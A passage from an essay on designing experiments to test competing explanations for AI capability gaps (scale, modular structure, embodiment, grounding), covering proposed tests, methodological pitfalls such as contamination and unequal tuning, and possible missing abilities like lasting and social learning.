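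This experiment could separate the scaling explanation from the case for built-in structure if researchers ran it at several model sizes. Rezaee recommends starting with one size and varying the complexity, which can't show whether the gap closes as models grow. Rezaee would also count a flat gap as evidence against a growing advantage for built-in structure, which is fair, but a large flat gap would still mean that the language model hadn't caught up. The experiment would provide little evidence about the other two explanations, because the specialised networks needn't contain modules and none of the systems tested takes actions.

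Bakshi's five predictions in *What General Intelligence Requires* are easier to check because they mostly use existing models and benchmarks:

1. Progress in grounding won't carry over to causal reasoning. A correlation above 0.7 between scores for the two, across at least ten families of models in the same year, would count against this.
2. The ability to pass on culture and the ability to work within institutions will rise and fall together more closely than either does with causal reasoning.
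3. No single advance will bring proportional gains in embodied and purely intellectual tasks within one generation of models. One release with gains within a factor of two of each other, using the same parameters and no task-specific training, would refute this.
4. Systems trained to handle conflicting incentives will coordinate better with other agents than systems of equal scale without that training.
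5. No single innovation will bring significant gains on three or more of Bakshi's constraints across different levels.

We can't identify a cause from the correlations in the first two predictions. Height and vocabulary are correlated in children because both increase with age, and a company with more computation may improve its models' grounding and causal reasoning for unrelated reasons. Bakshi warns that models share training data and ancestry, and therefore asks for comparisons between families of models. Such comparisons help, but different families can still grow at the same time.

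The third prediction cannot cleanly test whether intelligence needs a body, because a new release changes many things at once. If a model improved at both kinds of task, defenders of all three explanations could cite it as support. If it improved more at one kind, the tests could be the cause, since a model that already scores 95% in mathematics has little room to gain. The fourth prediction is the closest to a controlled experiment, but none of the three explanations is about incentives. Testing Bakshi's predictions could therefore refute Bakshi's own theory without telling the other explanations apart.

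In *Grounded Scaling*, Ding and Wang propose a much better controlled comparison. They would train the same architecture on equal amounts of data from three sources: verified commercial transactions, a realistic simulation, and text generated by models. They would then measure how efficiently each model learns and how soon repeated training on its own output makes it worse. Finding no measurable advantage from the commercial data would weaken their position.

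They say they would abandon their emphasis on predictable environments if predictability didn't affect success on long tasks across different fields. They would also retract their claim if agents completed more than 90% of tasks with at least eight steps on ordinary business platforms. An agent that is 90% reliable at each step should complete only about 43% of eight-step tasks.

They suggest an inexpensive first test, in which agents work with a simulated shop whose software sometimes returns wrong information, such as a false stock level. For a six-step task, their formula predicts that the success rate will fall to 26% when one response in five is wrong. The test would need at least 200 attempts at each error rate.

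The test of the three data sources would give some evidence about simulation and about whether self-generated data can replace real data as models scale. It couldn't test modules, because the architecture stays the same. It also couldn't separate the effects of acting and watching, because no model learns from a recording of another model's simulated experience. The shop test is even less useful for telling the explanations apart, since almost everyone expects wrong stock levels to cause failures. Agents that passed the 90% mark would refute Ding and Wang, but their success could come from a larger model, a better harness or practice in simulation.

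### How such experiments can mislead

Contaminated benchmarks can mislead, because a model that saw the test questions in training may appear to have learned a general skill. Of the 43 studies that Rezaee assessed, 88% didn't address this problem, and 86% didn't report enough to judge whether the computation budgets were equal. To prevent contamination, Rezaee proposes generating new rules for every run, using meaningless names in some tests, and holding back one kind of task until development is over. This works better than searching for leaked questions afterwards, which misses some.

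Unequal tuning can make one method look better than another that is equally good. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) examined optimisers, the programs that decide how to change a network's parameters during training. Developers of new optimisers often claimed that theirs were up to twice as fast as the standard one. But tuning just the step size in a popular training recipe could make the standard optimiser twice as fast. When the researchers tuned all the optimisers carefully, the best new ones were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one for models with 100 million parameters and only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion.

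The ranking sometimes changed near the end of training too. In the four-system experiment, researchers should therefore give every design the same tuning budget at each scale and compare the systems only after training ends. Equal tuning is especially important when testing modular systems, because their designers are likely to know them better than the monolithic systems used for comparison.

A simulator that resembles the test favours systems that act, because they can score well by relying on the simulator's mistakes. The physical tests should therefore use a different physics engine, and some should use a real robot. The scoring also needs care, because *WorldOracle* found that a model can predict that a robot's hand will reach the right place and still get the physical contact wrong.

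Modules can also contain the answer to a test. If designers know that the test involves falling objects and build in the law of gravity, a good score shows only that the designers knew physics. Extra information can make a general model's score misleading in the same way. Rezaee describes a language-based system that beat specialised ones at filling gaps in a database of facts, but it had written descriptions that the specialised systems couldn't use.

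Brehmer and colleagues handled this well in their collision experiments. They found that building in the fact that objects keep their shape substantially improved a network's predictions, so they built it into both networks they were comparing. Researchers running the larger experiment should give both designs the same facts in the same way and finish the modules before anyone chooses the test rules. They could also include a system with the same number of parts but with tasks divided among them in a deliberately unhelpful way. If that system did just as well, the particular functions of the modules wouldn't matter.

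Extending a trend beyond the measured range is probably the most tempting mistake, because the systems people care about are much larger than the ones researchers can afford to train repeatedly. In the invented scores, modules lose 2 points of advantage with every tenfold increase in computation, so they would become useless at 10^24 operations if the trend continued. Four measurements are weak support for that forecast. In real studies, the advantage of new optimisers shrank with scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's computational advantage over an older recurrent design grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as they required better performance. Their largest transformer had only about 29 million parameters, so their estimates for much larger models are extrapolations too.

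Researchers can test a trend by publishing a forecast and then training one larger set of systems. Extending the invented trends to 10^22 operations gives a predicted effect of 4 points for modules and 16 for acting. Training each system once would take 4 × 10^22 operations in total, nearly twice as many as all the earlier runs combined. The larger runs would be worth the money because a constant saving and a steeper curve can look identical over a short range.

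### When all three explanations are incomplete

The experiment could also find that none of the three factors closes the gap. Suppose people complete 90% of a set of tasks, and every system scores between 30% and 35% at all four scales, with or without modules and acting. A fourth factor might be missing, or the researchers might have built poor modules or a poor simulator. They should include some easier tasks on which earlier work has found a benefit from modules or from acting. If the expected benefits appear on those tasks but not on the main ones, a missing factor becomes more plausible.

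One ability that AI systems may lack is lasting learning after training ends. Researchers could let each system play an unfamiliar game 30 times, give it a hundred unrelated tasks, and then bring the game back with slightly different rules. A person would remember a good deal and adapt. If all the systems improved during the 30 games but started from nothing when the game came back, neither greater scale nor a simulated body would have given them lasting learning. Researchers could then add a version that keeps adjusting its parameters after training. If it retained the skill and kept its older abilities, this would be strong evidence that lasting learning had been missing.

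Bakshi argues that current systems lack this. They can save notes and retrieve them later, but as of early 2026 they didn't revise their own parameters as they gained experience. The parameters may not have to change, though, because a very good external memory might do the same job. Defenders of modules would then count the result as support for their explanation. The experiment should therefore compare the version that keeps learning with one that has a large, well-designed memory and the same computation budget.

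Another possible cause of the gaps is a poor ability to decide what is worth trying. Chen and colleagues got different results from the same learning method when they rewarded curiosity as well as success, so an agent's goals can matter as much as its size or its body. If systems learned a new game quickly once someone told them which actions to test, but rarely tested those actions on their own, better exploration would be a more promising remedy than more parameters. Open-ended work may present a similar problem. If systems of every size could fix faults only after someone named them, as Mollick's model did with its website, researchers should look for ways to teach judgement about quality, which none of the three explanations covers.

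AI systems may also lack social learning. People learn from teachers who notice their mistakes, and they ask questions when they don't know what someone wants. *Embodied AI Agents* lists systems that combine observation with interaction, but in 2025 it reported no known example of social learning in which an agent probes other people's intentions or beliefs. A test could have a simulated person make a vague request and answer questions about it. If all the systems did well with precise requests and badly with vague ones, and a short period of human teaching helped more than a tenfold increase in computation, the results would point to a social ability that the experiment's four original systems were never designed to learn.
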